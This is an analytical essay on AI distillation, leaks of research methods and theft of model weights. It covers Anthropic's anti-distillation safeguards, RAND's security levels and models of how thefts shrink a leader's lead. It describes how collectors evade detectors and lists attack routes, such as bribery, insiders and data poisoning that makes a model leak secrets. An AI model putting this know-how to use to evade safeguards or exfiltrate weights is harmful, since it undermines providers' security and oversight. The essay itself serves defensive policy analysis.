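No provider would want to make every customer's answers slower and worse, so it would do this only to customers it suspects of distillation. It would then have to choose whether to tell them. Anthropic faced a similar choice in June 2026 over safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model. It first made them invisible because visible safeguards can be probed and take longer to get right. After complaints, it apologised and called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

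Anthropic now tells customers when it refuses a request or passes it to a weaker model. WinBuzzer (2026) points out that these notices also show evaders what triggers the detector. Even so, invisible changes are worse for honest customers. A business can work around a refusal, but it can't correct for answers that have become worse without its knowledge, and it may blame its own software or stop trusting the model.

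### Charging for refusals and choosing customers

Clubic reports that since 24 September 2026 Anthropic has charged for some requests that its safeguards block, even when Claude writes no answer. This discourages collectors from trying many versions of a request until one gets through. If a refused request cost half as much as an answered one, and the safeguards refused 99 out of 100 requests, each answer would cost about 50 times its normal price.

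Customers who are wrongly refused also have to pay. At an error rate below 0.1%, the average bill hardly changes, but the charges fall mostly on the few customers whose work resembles collection. Charging is also a weak deterrent against collectors who use stolen credentials, because someone else gets the bill.

The strictest approach short of withholding a model from everyone is for the developer to sell it only to customers it has checked. Anthropic did something like this when it launched Claude Mythos Preview as part of a special project. Followers can't collect many outputs from a model they can't reach, and a developer can watch a few hundred customers much more closely than a few million. Outputs could still leak through a customer's staff or systems, and collectors can still use the developer's other models.

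The cost of restricting access to a short list of buyers depends on how much of the developer's business they provide. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) report in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A developer that restricted all its best models to such a list would therefore probably lose a large part of its income. Small companies and academics would lose access first, because they are the least worthwhile to check.

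### What Anthropic's defences achieved and cost

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence suggesting that the company's new measures together cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* more precisely reports that collectors now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. That figure doesn't cover final answers, which collectors may still gather in bulk.

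The result comes from Anthropic's own evaluations, and the company does not know how long its defences will hold against new techniques, as Clubic notes. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so a collector who switched to a route it can't see would look like a success for the defences. But the reported drop was at least tenfold, so the defences probably had some effect.

Defences against distillation have cost Anthropic some revenue, though the amount is uncertain. The company says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, la distillazione vale fino al 7% dei ricavi*, an Italian article that relies on unnamed sources, says Anthropic told investors that distillation accounted for 5 to 7% of its revenue. That would be $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion of the $16.3 billion the company took in during the first half of 2026.

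The 5 to 7% figure looks too high for distillation alone. At an illustrative average price of $10 per million tokens, the 190 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Chinese companies in September would have brought in perhaps $20 million to $50 million, based on Lambert's estimate of tokens per exchange. Even if Anthropic missed most of the copying, reaching $0.8 billion would take about 80 trillion tokens at that price. The figure may include everything Anthropic sold through the same resellers and false accounts, most of it to ordinary users.

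Lost revenue also overstates the cost of blocking collectors for a company that is short of chips. Anthropic lists the difficulty of securing enough computing power among its main business risks, so it can probably use the chips that served collectors for other customers or for research.

### Help from governments

When a collector spreads requests over several companies, each company sees only part of the campaign. The companies could counter this by sharing what they see. The Frontier Model Forum had begun to organise this by June 2026, but xAI was not a member. CNAS proposes a shared database of hashes, which are short codes computed from suspicious prompts. Two companies that find the same code would know they face the same campaign, without sharing their customers' prompts.

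Legal concerns have slowed the sharing of warnings about distillation between AI companies. Competitors who exchange information can break antitrust law, and the Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers. The act has an exception for protecting the provider's own property, but the exception's scope is unsettled. A separate antitrust exemption covers sharing information about cyber threats, but Congress had extended it only until 30 September 2026 while it considered a longer renewal. CNAS also doubts that distillation fits well within such rules, since those collecting a model's outputs misuse a paid service and don't break into anything. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to state publicly that companies may share these warnings, which would cost almost nothing.

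In its memorandum of 23 April, National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4), the White House promised that the government would share information with American AI companies and help them defend themselves, and previewed measures to hold foreign collectors accountable. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, which would direct the government to identify and punish collectors and could lead to sanctions. In July, Sokhansanj still described the bill as a proposal.

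Sanctions might fill a gap in existing export controls. The Commerce Department can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which restricts what Americans may sell to it. But the department does not treat access to a model over the internet as a controlled item, so an American provider might still be free to answer a listed company's requests. CNAS proposes an emergency presidential order that would first bar American providers from serving the Chinese developers and put full financial sanctions on the resellers. If the developers kept collecting outputs, they would face full sanctions too.

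Sokhansanj thinks sanctions would work better as punishment than as a way to stop distillation. He is probably right about companies that already use false identities, since a legal ban adds little to a block they have learned to evade. Full sanctions on the developers would hurt more, because companies like Alibaba could lose foreign customers and suppliers.

Sokhansanj mainly worries about rules that go too far. If the law treated a model's outputs as the provider's property, providers could also enforce that right against a university or a small American company that trains an open model. The developers of Olmo 3 used some distillation, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of producing open models. Sokhansanj adds that the leading laboratories themselves learned from open-source software, published research and everything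 people have written online. Stopping others from learning from these laboratories in turn would concentrate AI in a few companies.

This objection is strong against a new property right but much weaker against rules about false identities. CNAS limits its definition of adversarial distillation to unauthorised access on behalf of foreign adversaries, which excludes a graduate student with an honest account. Sokhansanj himself supports information sharing and prosecutions for evading bans. One of his reasons for restraint is also weaker now. He took DeepSeek's small count in the February disclosure as a sign that it copied no more than other companies do, but by July it was collecting on a far larger scale.

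Providers' technical defences may threaten open-model developers more than laws do. A law can exempt universities, but encryption hides Claude's reasoning from everyone, and a classifier can't easily tell an academic's distillation project from a competitor's. Providers could give verified researchers separate access with volume limits, though somebody would have to pay for the verification.

### What a 90% cut is worth in months

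Anthropic's defences have almost certainly reduced the benefit of copying Claude, measured in months of lead, by less than they reduced the data, because followers had collected far more than they needed. If the two fell in proportion, nearly all of the benefit would already be gone. Multiplying the September counts by Lambert's estimate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, then applying Anthropic's percentage reductions, gives an estimate of the tokens left after the defences.

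| Company | Tokens collected from Claude | Left after a 90% cut | Left after a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 1,500 to 3,800 billion | 150 to 380 billion | 15 to 38 billion |
| Moonshot AI | 230 to 580 billion | 23 to 58 billion | 2 to 6 billion |
| DeepSeek | 120 to 300 billion | 12 to 30 billion | 1 to 3 billion |
| Z.ai | 34 to 85 billion | 3 to 9 billion | Under 1 billion |

CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that DeepSeek's R1 needed only 6.4 billion tokens of fine-tuning data. After a 90% cut, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek would each still collect more than that, and Z.ai would collect about as much. A 99% cut would leave only Alibaba clearly above that amount. The table probably overstates what would be left, since many exchanges were not training examples and Anthropic's cut applies to reasoning, the most valuable part. But DeepSeek's total covers just two weeks, and a company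 that collected at a reduced rate for several months would make up some of the loss.

The benefit of more data also shrinks as the dataset grows. In the Qwen experiments described earlier, using only about 1,000 traces did not lower the largest student's score on science questions but cut its score on competition mathematics by more than half.

A simple way to represent this is to assume that each tenfold increase in data is worth the same number of months, starting from the smallest set that helps at all. If the full collection is worth *M* months and is *K* times as large as that smallest useful set, then cutting it by a factor *c* wins back

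*M* × ln(*c*) / ln(*K*) months,

up to a maximum of *M*. A 90% cut means *c* = 10. The table uses three months, near the low end of the estimates for distillation, and IFP's 6.5.

| Size of full collection compared with the smallest useful set | 90% cut, copying worth 3 months | 99% cut, copying worth 3 months | 90% cut, copying worth 6.5 months | 99% cut, copying worth 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
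| 100 times | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 times | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| 10,000 times | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 3.3 |

Nobody knows *K*, and it surely differs between skills. The middle row is a reasonable guess, since Alibaba's collection was several hundred times the size of R1's fine-tuning set and much smaller sets can still help. In that row, a 90% cut recovers a third of the months and a 99% cut recovers two-thirds.

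These gains would arrive slowly, because a trace remains useful until the follower's own model is about as good as the one that produced it. A company seven months behind the frontier that collected traces from the best American models in September 2026 could use them until roughly the spring of 2027. Newer traces are still better, which is presumably why MiniMax switched to Anthropic's new model within a day of its release.

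The same Chinese companies have also collected from GPT, Gemini and Grok, so if those models are nearly as good and less well protected, Anthropic's defences mainly send the collectors to its competitors. Third parties can also sell logs of ordinary customers' conversations. Chinese companies can learn from one another too, because once one of them has copied skills into its own model and published the weights, the rest can distil that model freely without breaking anyone's access controls. The defences therefore have to stop the most successful collector, since one company could still get through even if they reduced collection by 90% on average.

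If all the leading American providers achieved a lasting cut of 90 to 99%, the middle row suggests a gain of one to two months if distillation is worth three months, and two to four if IFP is right. Anthropic acting alone would gain less, perhaps a few weeks. Sharing information among the providers is therefore more valuable than further improving any one company's classifier.

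## How long research ideas stay secret and what that is worth

Even if every provider prevented others from distilling its models, followers could still copy the leaders' methods for building them. A method that doubles what a developer gets from its chips may fit in a few sentences, and a follower could use it without access to the leader's model.

In July 2026 RAND, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a detailed study of how to protect such methods. The study asked 20 experts how an attacker might obtain a company's algorithmic insights and what would stop the attack. Nearly all of the experts work in security and only one works in AI research, so the study is probably better on the attacks than on how the defences would burden researchers.

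### Why an idea is harder to protect than a file

A developer can keep a model's weights on a few well-guarded servers, and RAND's earlier framework for weights requires this at the second of its five security levels and above. A training method is spread across the code on researchers' machines, a design document, slides for management and the memories of the people who developed it. An attacker who can't copy the code may get the method by talking to someone who knows it.

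How hard a method is to keep secret depends on how complicated it is, how many employees need it, where they record it, and whether outsiders can detect it in the finished product. RAND found no strong link between a method's value and how easy it is to defend. The transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

Unlike stolen weights, a stolen method is useless until the thief trains a model with it, which takes chips and skilled engineers. But the method can also improve every later model. Some methods help large developers more than small ones. Epoch AI notes that the transformer saves proportionally more computing power in larger training runs, so a leak of such a method would be worth less to a follower with few chips.

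### How ideas reach followers

Reading published research is the easiest way to learn a rival's method. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists 17 innovations behind DeepSeek-V3, of which DeepSeek developed only five. The share developed elsewhere may be even higher, because developers tend to cite their own work. Leading companies now publish fewer papers about their improvements, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), so rivals can already learn less this way.

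People also take ideas with them when they change jobs. Some researchers have moved from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral, for example, though others move towards the leaders. Companies increasingly respond by suing rivals and former employees over trade secrets, according to *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* (Schliep, 2026). A court can order the return of files, but engineers will still remember which experiments failed. *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* (Berg, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI accused a former employee of giving Apple confidential files, though these concerned an unreleased product rather than a training method.

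Engineers at competing companies talk to each other even when nobody changes jobs. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) explains that this happens in many industries because specialised know-how often isn't published, developing it again is slow and expensive, and the people most likely to have it work for competitors with similar products. The same thing happens in AI. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post from the safety group Redwood Research, describe hearing gossip about one AI company from friends at another, and occasionally what seem to be important secrets. People at OpenAI and Anthropic also knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule for balancing a model's size against its training data, before Google DeepMind published them, though they may have worked the rule out for themselves.

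Companies that sell training data can pass a leader's advantage to its rivals without revealing a secret. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, a newsletter post from early 2026, reports an example that people at AI companies gave its writer in Beijing. A leading company pays about $10 million for a set of expert-labelled examples and gets one or two months of exclusive use. The supplier then sells part of the set to companies such as Z.ai and MiniMax for $1 million to $2 million. In one version, the follower first distils a model trained on the full set, then buys a smaller part to fill the gaps, and gets 80 to 90% of the capability for a tenth to a fifth of the cost.

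The story is second-hand, and no published contracts or sales confirm it. If it is true, a leader could lengthen the lag without any security measures, by paying for longer exclusivity or producing the data itself. RAND doesn't count raw datasets as algorithmic insights, so its levels cover this route only where a supplier also learns the leader's methods.

Spies can use any of these routes deliberately. RAND's list includes bribery, extortion, seduction, coaxing information from a talkative employee and getting a spy hired. American prosecutors have charged a former Google employee with stealing AI code to take to China, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how common such thefts are.

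Finally, a follower can study the product. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a SemiAnalysis article (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), describes a cycle in which a leader releases something new and its rivals identify the key advance, reverse-engineer it and build their own. A product can also lead rivals to devote chips to an approach without revealing any technical details, as ChatGPT did. A leader can't prevent this by guarding its offices and can only hold the product back or sell it to fewer people.

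### RAND's five levels of protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal an insight and grouped them into nine categories, including compromised passwords, supply-chain attacks, human intelligence and physical access. They took 38 from RAND's work on weights and added six that matter specifically for ideas. These are risks from former employees, eliciting insights in conversation, watching an organisation from outside, surveillance inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

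The experts judged several of the 44 attacks feasible even for amateurs, including those that use exposed passwords, badly configured systems or former employees. These attacks exploit the defender's mistakes, so ordinary good practice stops many of them. Stopping an intelligence agency is much harder. Each of RAND's five insight security levels describes what a company would probably need to keep out a certain kind of attacker.

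| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of measures | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Software that detects intrusions | Minimal |
| 2 | A professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it, exit procedures for leavers | Minimal |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, screening of new staff, no personal devices | Noticeable |
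| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's resources | Networks cut off from the internet, two people present for access to sensitive insights, travel restrictions | Probably reshapes how the company works |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with several years, up to $1 billion and a state's resources | No remote work, staff confined to one compartment, living quarters on site | Severe |

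The levels are cumulative, and a company must also protect its weights to an appropriate level, since weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them. The main principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that no single employee can give away all of it. This is hard in AI research, because researchers often need to combine findings from several areas.

RAND thinks many frontier developers may already have the measures in the first two levels, and that defence contractors routinely work under conditions like those of level 3. The experts disagreed about whether the highest levels are worth their cost. Some measures at levels 4 and 5 take years to prepare and may need government help. RAND also makes a weaker claim for level 5 than for the other levels, saying only that it "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable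 states. No level prevents a follower from finding a method independently or inferring it from a released product.

A government could make ideas secret by law, as the United States did with nuclear weapons research. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* argues that such controls would be unlikely to work for long, would hold back useful research and would be easy to abuse.

### What a secret is worth in months

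RAND gives the growth rates needed to calculate what insights are worth, though unlike the AI 2027 security forecast, which tries to quantify the effect of thefts, it doesn't estimate the value of particular insights. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain in efficiency each year. Combining this with fivefold annual growth in computing power gives the rule of thumb that effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. The calculations below use the similar thirteenfold rate implied by IFP's figures.

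The months-equivalent formula gives two quite different values for a secret method that doubles efficiency:

- 12 × ln 2 / ln 3, or about 7.6 months, if only methods improve
- 12 × ln 2 / ln 13, or about 3.2 months, if total effective compute grows thirteenfold a year

The smaller value applies to a lead today, because the frontier has been adding chips as well as better methods. The larger value, 7.6 months to replace a doubling, would apply if the leaders' computing power stopped growing, for example because companies agreed to limit it or ran out of electricity. Only new methods could then advance the frontier. A follower with a fixed number of chips would also need 7.6 months to make up a doubling if its own methods improved threefold a year.

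The threefold figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a plausible range of several-fold to tenfold or more each year, and changing some statistical assumptions can shift an estimate by nearly a factor of ten. If methods improved tenfold a year and computing power fivefold, a doubling would be worth only about 2.1 months. Epoch AI also suspects that better data explains most of the gain, which would make data suppliers a more serious leak risk than RAND's definition implies.

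These values assume that the follower never finds the method, but followers usually do find it on their own. Suppose strict security prevents a leak that would have happened two months after the leader's discovery under ordinary security. The leader then gains only the time between that date and the follower's own discovery. The next table spreads that gain over the year starting on that date.

| Follower finds the method itself after | Extra time secret | Average extra lead if chips and methods both grow | Average extra lead if only methods grow |
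|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months | 0.5 months | 1.3 months |
| 8 months | 6 months | 1.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 14 months | 12 months | 3.2 months | 7.6 months |

Once the follower has the method and has trained a model with it, the extra lead disappears, except for whatever the leader built with it in the meantime. A leader therefore needs a steady supply of secrets to keep a longer lead. If methods improve by a factor *a* each year, total effective compute grows by a factor *g*, and the follower learns every method *D* months late, the delay adds

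*D* × ln(*a*) / ln(*g*) months

to the lag. With *a* at 3 and *g* at 13, each month of delay adds about 0.43 months of lead. It adds less than a full month because chips account for the rest of the frontier's growth, and chips don't leak in conversation.

| Extra delay on every secret method | All the gains come from methods the leader can hide | Half the gains come from methods everyone knows |
|---|---|---|
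| 3 months | 1.3 months | 0.6 months |
| 6 months | 2.6 months | 1.3 months |
| 12 months | 5.1 months | 2.6 months |

The second column is probably too generous, since followers invent methods themselves and everyone uses published research.

### How long secrets have lasted

The best-known secret of recent years is OpenAI's method for training models to reason before they answer. Buck and Anders point out that an early version, known as Q*, existed by November 2023, but OpenAI didn't release o1 until September 2024. So OpenAI kept the capability to itself for about ten months. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after o1. In SemiAnalysis's tests, an improved R1 matched the first version of o1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1's release.

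This case suggests that secrecy works better before a release than after it. But by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more time to think, so DeepSeek might have produced a reasoning model in 2025 even if OpenAI had never released one.

Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis also compared three periods of AI development and found that open models take about half as long to catch up in each new period. In the first, Meta's Llama 3.1 matched GPT-3.5 Turbo after roughly 17 months. In the reasoning period, the improved R1 caught up after 8.5 months. In the current period of models that carry out long tasks, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

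Three periods are weak evidence of a trend, and a drop from 8.5 months to six is less than a halving. SemiAnalysis chose the models and the tests, and its staff still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own work, although Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores higher on those tests. The count also starts at a model's release, and GPT-4, for example, had finished training 218 days before that.

Matching a model takes more than knowing its methods, so the methods must have spread faster than these times suggest. If a training run takes about three months, the followers had working versions of the key ideas roughly two to six months after each release in the last two periods. Distillation also helped them, so it is hard to say how much of their speed came from ideas.

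*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the dangers of advanced AI, estimates the speed of catching up more directly. For a given score on the Artificial Analysis index, it tracks the least training compute any model had used to reach that score by each date. Across scores, the median fall in this minimum was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The author expects a rate of 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between twofold and 200-fold.

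A critic objected that inefficient models such as xAI's Grok 3 inflated the result, and that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the tests. When the author removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic still agreed that the older threefold estimate for pre-training is too low for a follower that is catching up.

We can use MIRI's rates to calculate a lag. Suppose a follower has one-sixteenth of the leader's computing power, as in IFP's estimate, and the follower's computing power grows fivefold a year.

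| Yearly fall in the computing needed to match an older frontier model | Follower's lag |
|---|---|
| 3-fold (older estimate, pre-training only) | 12.3 months |
| 16-fold (MIRI's median) | 7.6 months |
| 20-fold (the author's expectation) | 7.2 months |
| 60-fold (MIRI's weighted average) | 5.8 months |

The middle rows are close to the observed lag of seven months. The agreement is partly luck, since the author's full range would give about five to fourteen months. The five-month difference between the first and third rows is a useful upper limit on the effect of leaked ideas. It also includes everything else that makes following easier than leading, such as distillation and tuning to tests, along with progress in post-training that the older estimate left out.

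Information also leaked from companies in older industries, but more slowly. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield reported, using data from 100 American companies, that rivals generally knew about a company's development decisions within 12 to 18 months and the details of a new product or process within about a year. If AI methods took a year to spread, the delay would be worth about five months of lead under the second formula above. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* gives a delay of 3.3 years for science passing between companies, but that figure is based on when citations to scientific papers are most frequent, and a company can know about an idea long before it publishes anything that cites it.

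AI companies seem to keep secrets for less time than the companies Mansfield studied. Buck guesses that joining a leading AI company would be as useful to him as seeing semi-public information, including rumours, 2.5 months early. He is a well-connected researcher interested in safety, so a developer in Beijing might have to wait longer for the same news. He also expects leading companies to become more secretive if their own AI systems speed up their research.

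Strict secrecy might keep followers from working out each method, through products or their own experiments, for another three to six months. By the table above, that would add between about half a month and two and a half months to the lead. The added delay is a guess, because no leading company has yet tried to keep its methods secret at RAND's higher levels. A shortage of chips could make the delay longer. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest past advances took a lot of computing power to develop and test, which would slow followers trying to rediscover them.

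### Secrets and a bigger cluster

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put a much higher value on secrecy in June 2024. He predicted that within a few years algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than a cluster of chips ten or a hundred times as large, and that American companies would be years ahead if they could protect those breakthroughs. He expected the companies to leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months unless security improved greatly.

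If better methods tripled what a leader got from its chips each year, the leader would need about 25 months of complete secrecy to get ten times as much from them as a follower whose methods stood still, and about 50 months to get a hundred times as much. A lead of six to nine months in methods gives an advantage of only 1.7 to 2.3 times, while IFP estimates that the leaders' current advantage in chips is about sixteenfold.

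Aschenbrenner expected further gains beyond the threefold trend, and a single breakthrough can exceed the average. Epoch AI thinks reasoning gave a much larger boost than most other innovations. For some months before R1, the method behind reasoning models may have been worth about as much as Aschenbrenner claimed, but it didn't stay secret for long.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tested whether leading developers have a "secret sauce" by comparing the performance and training compute of 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. Some developers got more performance from the same computing power, but at the frontier, differences in training compute explained 80 to 90% of the differences in performance.

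This counts against the idea that any company currently has a secret as valuable as a tenfold larger cluster. It is weaker evidence about what secrecy could achieve, because if companies learned each other's methods within months, their efficiency would look similar and computing power would explain most of the differences. Aschenbrenner could say that this is what he would expect, given the leaks he warned about.

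His forecast of leaks is also hard to judge. He correctly named reinforcement learning and synthetic data among the likely sources of the next breakthrough. DeepSeek published R1 seven months later, before the 12 to 24 months had begun, so China got the breakthrough sooner than he feared. But it may have done so without theft, since DeepSeek described its training method in detail and no public evidence shows that it stole OpenAI's method. The lack of evidence doesn't rule out theft, because someone can steal an idea by remembering a conversation.

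Aschenbrenner thought secrets were defensible because only dozens of people at a company need the key details of a breakthrough. His example was trading firms, which keep their advantage even though an employee could give it away in an hour. The comparison is imperfect because an AI company, unlike a trading firm, sells the public a product, and rivals can learn from it what is possible and sometimes how it works.

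His argument would become stronger if AI systems began to speed up research. If methods improved tenfold a year while computing power still grew fivefold, a six-month delay would be worth 3.2 times as many chips instead of 1.7, and would add about 3.5 months to the lead instead of 2.6.

Aschenbrenner also accepted that strict security might slow a laboratory's research by 10%, which he thought was a small loss compared with having everything stolen. Against a follower that invents its own methods at full speed, a 10% slowdown in the leader's methods would shorten the lead by about half a month each year. At that rate, a gain of 2.6 months from secrecy would last about five years. A follower that depends on the leader's ideas would slow down too, so the lead would shrink less. But a company that adopted strict security alone would immediately lose ground to its American competitors, and Aschenbrenner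 concluded that all the leading laboratories would have to adopt it together.

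## Why one theft of weights could erase a lead

Stolen weights are a finished model, so a theft cuts the follower's lag to almost nothing as soon as the thief can run them. Distillation and leaked ideas shorten the lag gradually, because the follower still has to train its own model.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) compares the cost of training a model with the cost of running one. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). To run stolen weights, a thief needs only chips and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights.

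A theft is also permanent, because nobody can take back a copied file. A provider that catches a company distilling its model can at least close the company's accounts.

### How the lead shrinks and recovers

Suppose a follower has a structural lag of 13 months, IFP's estimate of how far Chinese companies would trail without copying, and steals the leader's newest model. Its lag drops to zero. A month later the leader has a better model and the follower still has the stolen one, so the lag is one month. The lag keeps growing by a month each month until, 13 months after the theft, the follower's own newest model is as good as the stolen one. After that, the lag stays at 13 months.

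Over the 13 months after the theft, the follower is on average 6.5 months behind instead of 13. With a structural lag of 6.5 months, the same theft would shorten the lead by an average of 3.25 months, and only for 6.5 months. Doubling the structural lag doubles both the size of the loss and how long it lasts, so the total loss is four times as large.

A determined state would try more than once. The following model of repeated thefts is only an illustration and comes from no published source. Suppose thefts succeed at random, at an average rate of *h* per month, and each one takes the leader's newest model. The chance that no theft has succeeded in the past *t* months is e^(−*ht*), which is also the chance that the lag is at least *t* months. Adding up these chances for every *t* from zero to the structural lag *L* gives

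average lead = (1 − e^(−*hL*)) / *h*.

| How often a theft succeeds, on average | Structural lag of 6.5 months | Structural lag of 13 months | Structural lag of 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.5 | 13.0 | 24.0 |
| Every five years | 6.2 | 11.7 | 19.8 |
| Every two years | 5.7 | 10.0 | 15.2 |
| Every year | 5.0 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| Every six months | 4.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 |

Theft shortens a long lead more than a short one. One theft every two years takes less than a month off a 6.5-month lead, three months off a 13-month lead and almost nine months off a 24-month lead, the top of the range that Anthropic hopes for. The average lead can't exceed the average time between thefts, so a leader whose best model is stolen once a year can't keep an average lead of more than 12 months, however many chips it has.

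Theft also makes other defences less valuable. If IFP is right, ending distillation would lengthen the Chinese companies' lag from 6.5 to 13 months, a gain of 6.5 months. With a theft every two years the gain would be 4.3 months, and with a theft every year it would be 2.9. If companies that could no longer distil responded by stealing weights every year instead of every two years, the average lead would grow only from 5.7 to 7.9 months.

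The averages understate the problem for a leader that wants to slow down. The lag recovers after a theft only because the leader keeps improving its models. If the leader has paused, a thief can build on its best model. A leader that plans to use up a 13-month lead therefore needs 13 months without a theft. The chance of that is 58% if thefts succeed on average once every two years, and 34% if they succeed on average once a year.

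The model makes two assumptions that probably err in opposite directions. It assumes a constant theft rate, although a company that discovered a theft would surely improve its security. It also assumes that the thief runs the stolen model unchanged. A capable follower could keep training it, which would make the lag grow back more slowly. In the formula, halving the speed at which the lag recovers has the same effect as doubling the theft rate. With one theft every two years, this slower recovery would reduce the average of a 13-month lead from 10 months to 7.9.

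### What the thief gains and still lacks

A thief mainly lacks the chips to run many copies. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027, Dean (2025) expects the weights of a frontier model to take up about 8 terabytes in December 2026. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so about 100 H100s could hold one copy, and any large Chinese AI company has that many. Serving hundreds of millions of users or running thousands of copies as researchers takes vastly more chips, and Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones.

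The thief also lacks the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks, though that software can leak too. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary on security at AI companies. The thief doesn't get the developer's staff, training data or next model either. The weights may reveal some of the developer's methods, but a follower that could build the next model quickly would already have been closer behind.

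A thief that has the weights can distill the model without limit. It has no accounts to lose and no encryption to defeat, because it runs the model itself and sees all of the reasoning. It can also read the probability that the model gives to every possible next word, which commercial customers can't. At RAND's 2024 price for running a model, generating the two to five trillion tokens that Chinese companies collected from Claude would cost roughly $10 million to $25 million. Today's models may cost more to run, but even several times that amount would be affordable. A single theft could therefore undo all of providers' defenses against distillation.

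Distillation also eases the shortage of chips. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, warns that Chinese developers could transfer a stolen model's skills into smaller, cheaper models. The small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 were worse than R1, so a follower would have to choose between running many copies of a weaker model and a few copies of the stolen one.

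A thief can also retrain a model to remove its safeguards, but may not need to. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists the kinds of models that companies use internally, including versions without safeguards, models that researchers trained to misbehave for safety experiments, and versions with extra training in dangerous skills. Any of these could be more harmful in a thief's hands than the public model. A thief who stole a model before its release would also have it before the leader's own customers.

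Theft matters most once models do much of the AI research. A company that steals today's best programming model gets a good assistant, but one that steals a model able to plan, run and interpret experiments gets something closer to the leader's research staff.

In Dean's forecast, AI doubles the speed of research at the leading American company by December 2026 and makes it five times as fast by April 2027. At that speed, a two-month lead equals ten months of progress at the old pace, and a theft would erase all of it. The stolen model would also become outdated five times as fast, so a leader that prevented a second theft could rebuild its advantage quickly. The outcome would then depend mainly on whether the thief had enough chips to run its new AI researchers. In the scenario, China steals the leader's best model in early 2027, and AI goes from making its research 1.5 times as fast in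 December to 4 times as fast in April. These figures are forecasts, and nobody has yet seen how a follower would use a stolen model in research.

### RAND's scale for protecting weights

RAND based its scale on interviews with 32 experts, including national security officials and staff of leading AI companies. It defined each level by the strongest kind of attacker that a system at that level could probably keep out. RAND's later study of research insights covers the same kinds of attackers but different protections.

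| Level | Attacks it should mostly stop | Examples of protections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | Access logs, secure logins, basic staff training |
| 2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | Weights only on servers, a record of every copy, outside reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by more than one person |
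| 4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | A list of the only programs allowed to run, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated networks, special hardware that runs a model without releasing its weights |

RAND doesn't offer the levels as a formal standard or a guarantee. It wanted developers to start early on long-term projects, including the level 5 protections in the table.

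Many of the protections take advantage of the weights' size. A file of several terabytes is hard to move unnoticed if a company limits how much data can leave.

RAND thought developers could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year. These include storing all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access and having outside experts test the defences. At the top level of security, however, RAND judged it "currently not feasible" to protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers. It thought the necessary defences might take about five years to develop, which from 2024 would mean about 2029.

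Selling a model makes it harder to protect, because customers expect to reach it online at any hour. The developer can't isolate the model as it could if only its own researchers used it.

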